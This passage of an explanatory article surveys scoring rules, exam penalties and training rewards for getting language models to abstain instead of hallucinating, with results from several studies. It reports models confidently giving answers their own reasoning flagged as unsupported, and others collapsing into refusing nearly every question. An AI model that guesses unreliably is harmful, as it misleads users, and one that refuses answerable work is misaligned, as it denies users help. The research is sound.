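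p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c equals p. Exaggerating and false modesty both cost points.

This is closely related to open rubrics. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at different thresholds. For the Brier score, the mixture gives every threshold equal weight. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence c is above t and otherwise takes the reward t. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)²/2 and a wrong one earns 1/2 − c²/2. At 80% confidence, that is 0.98 if the answer is right and 0.18 if it is wrong. The average over a whole test is

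(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2.

One run with stated confidence can be scored at every threshold, so nobody has to choose a single L. Weighting the thresholds equally is still a choice, though, and a hospital would want more weight on high ones. This method is also cheaper than an open-rubric test, which needs new answers for each stated penalty and cost $2,778.56 in the four-model experiment.

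Humanity's Last Exam already has models state their confidence, but it reports calibration error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly can get a calibration error of zero by giving 20% confidence to every answer. Its Brier score would be 0.16, compared with 0 for a model that gives 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones.

The exam's creators describe calibration error as a loose indicator of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that it measures only how well a model rates its answers after giving them. A false answer with 5% confidence still reaches the user, who may ignore the number. The two extreme models described earlier both stated 0% confidence, so each gets 0.5 on the averaged score above, the same as a program that always abstains. The equal scores make sense because a system that showed only answers above a confidence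 threshold would never show any of theirs.

But scoring stated confidence assumes that the model or an application will act on it. Wang and colleagues found that models usually don't, so a good Brier score doesn't show that a model will withhold doubtful answers. An application could apply the threshold itself, but this also requires care. When Moon adjusted models' self-assessments using one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another set, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than always abstaining.

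Teachers have a compromise that leaves room for hedges, called confidence-based marking, in which the test-taker picks one of three confidence levels for each answer. *Check The Scoreboard*, a 2026 comparison of exam-style scoring for language models, lists the scores as 1, 2 or 3 points for a right answer at low, medium or high confidence, and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one. Medium confidence gives the best expected score when the chance of being right is between two-thirds and 80%, and high confidence does above 80%. "I think it's in October" could count as a low- or medium-confidence answer, though someone would have to decide which.

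### What human exams found

Kalai and colleagues present exams with negative marking as a precedent, but the SAT, the best-known American example, dropped the practice. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. With five options, a blind guess had an expected score of zero. Answering raised the expected score if the chance of being right was above 20%, so a student who could rule out even one option should have guessed.

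The College Board (2014) announced a redesigned SAT with no penalty for wrong answers, starting in 2016. Education Week (2014) reported that the organization wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and have students give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* supports part of this concern. In its experiment, everyone answered every question when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the researchers found no difference in knowledge or confidence. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse.

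When Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank, according to *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020). Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students. In a randomized exam at a Spanish university, however, women did better than men on the part without penalties, and by even more on the part with them.

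Letting people express degrees of doubt may avoid some of this. In a study reported in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026), women scored higher than men when participants earned money for correct answers and could spread their answer over several options according to how sure they were.

A penalty for wrong answers makes a student's score depend on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge, which is unfair if the exam is supposed to measure knowledge. This objection is much weaker for language models, because users need to know how willing a model is to guess. The College Board's complaint about strategy still applies, since a developer can tune a model to a familiar scoring instruction, much as a tutor teaches students when to guess.

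### Few benchmarks have adopted it

No major leaderboard appears to have added stated penalties to its questions. *Check The Scoreboard* is probably the closest thing to open-rubric versions of existing tests. It tried six alternative scoring schemes on questions from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA with up to 31 models. Its negative marking scheme lets models abstain and sets the penalty so that a blind guess scores zero on average.

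This hardly changed the ranking, which correlated highly with the ranking by plain accuracy under both negative marking and confidence-based marking. With four options, the threshold is only 25%, and models rarely abstained on the two easier tests. A penalty that only cancels the expected gain from blind guessing is probably too small to affect leading models much on multiple-choice tests, whereas a penalty of 1 made a large difference on SimpleQA.

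Some newer benchmarks separate errors from abstentions without stating a penalty. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, gives them an explicit way to decline and reports correct answers, declined answers and confident errors separately. Accuracy is the primary measure. The rate of confident errors is the main safety measure, because a hospital can pass a declined question to a person but can't do that with an error it hasn't noticed. Because the benchmark doesn't tell models of any penalty for wrong answers, it can't show whether they would become more careful if the penalty increased.

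## Training rewards: from correctness only to credit for abstaining

Since models often ignore a penalty stated in the question, researchers have also tried building one into the training reward.

The standard way to teach models to reason is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The model writes several responses to a question with a known answer, and a checker (a simple program or another model) compares each one with the answer key. A correct answer earns 1, and any other response, including "I don't know", earns 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

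### How a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention

If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, answering has an expected reward of 0.3 and abstaining has a reward of 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, as it is in an exam without negative marking.

A common training procedure called GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes 12 responses to a question, of which 3 are right, 7 are wrong and 2 abstain. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average, while the wrong answers and abstentions are 0.25 below it, so training makes both less likely. If no response in the group is right, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This reward therefore discourages abstaining whenever a guess in the group is right, and never encourages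 it.

### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much prednisone to give it. Others rest on a false premise, concern the future or depend on personal taste. The mathematics and science questions are existing test problems with everything before the final question deleted.

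The tests covered 20 models, including two reasoning models and the chat models they were built from. They also covered Tülu 3, an open model series with a copy published after each stage of training. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have and its accuracy on answerable questions.

| Model | Abstained when it should have | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
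| Its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| Its reasoning version, s1.1 | 43% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B before reinforcement learning | 53% | 74% |
| Tülu 3 8B after it | 51% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B before reinforcement learning | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 70B after it | 66% | 79% |

The paper's headline figure, a 24% reduction in abstention from reasoning training, is the average of the drops in the first two pairs, which were 20 and 28 percentage points. Those pairs don't isolate the effect of the reward. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, so the reward affected it only indirectly. The researchers also added "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which may have encouraged a definite reply.

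The Tülu pairs isolate the effect of the reward much better, because the two models in each pair differ only in the reinforcement learning stage. That stage lowered abstention by just one or two points. The stage before it, training on preference data, had raised abstention by 10 points at both model sizes, so preference data doesn't always teach models to abstain less. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scored close to its chat model GPT-4o on abstention, at 66% against 69%.

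All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. More recent leading models vary widely in how much they guess on AA-Omniscience. That benchmark tests how models respond when they lack knowledge, not how they handle faulty questions, but the variation suggests that a developer can build a very capable model without making it guess.

The reasoning models often had the information they needed to abstain. One problem in *AbstentionBench* is to find how fast a ladder is sliding down a wall, without being given its length or any other speed. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It then tried various lengths and gave 6√2 meters per second as its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This fits the earlier evidence from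 inside smaller models, where the push toward abstaining existed but was too weak.

### The same models before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four small open models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Only correct answers earned a reward. Each question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

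Abstention on unanswerable questions dropped sharply in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards, three of the models abstained on at most 9% of the questions in each of three test sets, and the fourth on at most 16%. This is stronger evidence that correctness-only training can reduce abstention than the *AbstentionBench* pairs provide. The much smaller drop in Tülu suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model and the rest of the training.

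Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. On a set of unanswerable word problems, three of the models now abstained 79–85% of the time, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstained only 4% of the time. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly stayed the same or fell by up to 5 points. It fell by 3 to 10 points on one set, but that set had only 40 problems.

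This remedy covers only some of the cases in which a model should say "I don't know." Abstaining on a solvable problem still earned 0, even if the model did not know how to solve it, so models learned to spot faulty questions rather than gaps in their own knowledge. The factual questions in the tests were also ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The training data had errors too. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% were not valid. If such a problem was still solvable, the reward penalized the correct solution.

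### A reward with three levels

A training reward has to score wrong answers and abstentions differently on ordinary questions to teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the net score as its reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

For the model with a 30% chance of being right, answering now has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it should abstain. In the group of 12 responses, the average reward is (3 − 7)/12, or about −0.33. The abstentions are now 0.33 above average and the wrong answers 0.67 below it. The right answers are still 1.33 above average, so training also reinforces answering correctly.

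Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, once with a right-or-wrong reward and once with the three-level reward. The next table gives average results over CRAG and three other question sets when the model could consult retrieved documents. The unanswered share is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score |
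|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

The two trained models had the same starting point, data and training algorithm, so the difference in reward must be why one almost never abstained and the other abstained on more than a third of the questions. Comparisons of finished commercial models can't show this, because developers change many things at once. The experiment directly supports the argument that right-or-wrong scoring makes models guess, at least when that scoring is used as a training reward.

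Accuracy was nearly 8 points lower with the three-level reward than with the right-or-wrong reward. The model trained with the three-level reward scores higher overall if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.27 points.

The abstentions were also fairly well placed. On a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no version could answer, the version with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time and gave wrong answers to the rest. The version with the right-or-wrong reward gave wrong answers to nearly the whole subset.

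Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering with confidence p has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, so the confidence threshold is (1 + a)/2. The table shows the results on CRAG, and its last column applies a penalty of three points per error.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score | Score at L = 3 |
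|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but this depends on using the net score, which has the same 50% threshold as that reward. With a penalty of 3, which matches the 75% threshold, the model that earned half a point for abstaining does best. The choice of L therefore also matters in training, where it is harder to undo because changing it means retraining the model.

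### Too much abstention

Several attempts to teach abstention have produced models that hardly ever answer.

An older method, R-Tuning, uses worked examples instead of rewards. In their version, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was right, they changed the question's answer to "I don't know", then trained the model to reproduce the new answers. On grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the model abstained on 91.3% of problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83% right before this training. The model trained with the three-level reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. Imitation probably taught the R-Tuning model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. Training with a reward compares an abstention with the model's own answers to the same question, so it discourages abstaining when most of those answers are right.

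Even a well-designed reward can fail if the checker misjudges answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 70% of the time but the checker accepts only half of its correct answers, the model earns a point on 35% of its attempts, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

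*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the abstention reward more widely than any other study. It trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and unanswered.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
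|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models stopped abstaining at the lowest reward for abstaining. This is expected because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, exactly the threshold for answering.

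Granite lost little reward by collapsing into constant abstention. It earned 0.30 points per question by always abstaining, and would have earned about 0.32 if it had kept answering the questions it answered when the reward for abstaining was 0. Training therefore gave it only a weak incentive to keep answering. The difference matters much more to users, because a model that never answers is useless to them.

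Jha and colleagues present Qwen's result at a reward of 0.3 as a marked reduction in hallucination. Compared with the untrained model, wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points, so the net score hardly changed. At a reward of 0, training mostly replaced right answers with abstentions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The opposite failure appeared on open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training and never did afterward. A reward can reinforce only responses that the model sometimes produces. If none of the sampled responses is an abstention, the three-level reward ranks them exactly as the right-or-wrong reward does.

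Jha and colleagues got around this by first training the model on examples in which they had changed a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". The model then abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. The version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the first step removed far more correct answers than errors. The abstaining version scores higher only if each error loses nearly four times as many points as a correct answer earns.

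Wasted abstentions also occur without training. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, rate their support for the facts they needed before answering. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of the questions. However, Şenol counted 69% of the abstentions as wasted, presumably because the model would have been right. Abstaining at random would have wasted about 87%, but the models still lost roughly two correct answers for each error they avoided.

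### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-level reward has no level for a hedged answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead have the model answer every question and state its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

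The squared error is the Brier score described earlier, which averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p) for an answer with a chance p of being right. Subtracting it from p, the average reward for correctness, gives an expected reward of

p² − (c − p)².

Reporting honest confidence therefore still earns the highest average reward, p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

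The reward needs both parts because, with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, has the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a fixed reward for correctness can't always outweigh it.

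The three-level reward is a special case of the confidence reward in which a model can state only 100% or 0% confidence. At 100%, the confidence reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At 0%, it is 0 either way, the same as for abstaining. The table compares the expected rewards for the model with a 30% chance of being right.

| Reward | Abstain | Answer with certainty | Answer with 30% confidence |
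|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three-level | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Confidence | 0 (as 0% confidence) | −0.4 | 0.09 |

Under the confidence reward, an answer with honestly stated confidence has a positive expected reward unless it has no chance of being right. The model therefore learns to give its guesses with a confidence level rather than withhold them. Someone else, such as the application's developer, has to decide which answers are too doubtful to show.

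Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty about the answers, then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
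| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence. Training with the confidence reward nearly eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

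Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration error doesn't measure. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the model trained with the confidence reward gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Even with this improvement, a filter based on the model's confidence scores would let through many errors and block many correct answers.

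The benefit carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where calibration error was still high, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 written examples of how to analyze uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the examples. They suspect the model forgot some of what it knew.

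Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. The prompt stated a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0.

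The researchers trained the model with four versions of reinforcement learning, three times each. With the two filters, the original model always answered, and a second step estimated the chance that the answer was right. The simpler filter prompted the same model to judge whether its answer was true, then corrected the result for overconfidence. The other, called a selector, was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 of its own answers, each marked right or wrong.

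The table gives average results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. All the training and calibration questions came from TriviaQA, so the NQ-Open results measure transfer to a new set of questions. Scores are per hundred questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
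| Best reinforcement learning version | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. The other three versions of reinforcement learning scored slightly below zero, and the differences among the four were too unstable to show which changes helped.

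On NQ-Open, always abstaining beat every method. Here too, the selector had become better than the simple filter at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it still let through too many errors for such strict thresholds. A developer who tested the selector only on TriviaQA would have expected it to be useful.

The comparison doesn't show that filtering is generally better than training the model to abstain. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, whereas the selector used 2,000. Terven and colleagues also checked answers by exact matching, a strict rule that can make abstention look too attractive. When they reviewed a selected sample, 40 of the 62 answers that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting these errors hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, but it could not undo their effect on training.

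In an earlier phase of the project, the same model scored 17 points per hundred questions higher on TriviaQA, and 31 higher on NQ-Open, when trained with a penalty for errors than when trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Both versions were scored with the penalty, which probably favored the one trained with it, but the gap is large. Training can therefore undo much of the harm of correctness-only rewards, even if a filter gives better results for less work. The three selectors took about 2 hours to train in total, compared with 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

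A filter also lets different users apply different thresholds to the same model, but it adds a scoring step for every answer.

### Long answers, agents and commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer that a checker can mark right or wrong. A long answer contains many claims, and a single reward for the whole answer could easily encourage too much abstention. If a report makes 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 45%. If one error made the whole report count as wrong, the three-level reward would train the model not to write it, even though it would contain less than one false claim on average. A better reward would score each claim separately, so the model could leave out or hedge the doubtful ones. But this requires a checker that can verify every claim, and a model could still raise its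 score by padding the report with safe, trivial statements.

As mentioned earlier, agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, made more calls to unavailable tools after training on school mathematics. According to Ravikumar, telling the models not to make such calls helped only slightly. Further training on preferred and rejected responses reduced the calls, but also made the models less useful. So the habit of always producing something can spread from mathematics to tool use. Abstaining may not spread as easily, since Terven and colleagues had trouble even when moving from one set of trivia questions to another.

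It is still unclear whether leading developers use rewards like these in their commercial models. *TruthRL* came mostly from researchers at Meta, but it trained openly available models for research, so it is weak evidence about Meta's own products. A penalty for wrong answers would tend to produce frequent abstentions like GPT-5-mini's and a low hallucination rate like Gemini 4 Argon's, but worked examples or preference data could have the same effect, so we can't tell from the models' behavior alone which method their developers used.
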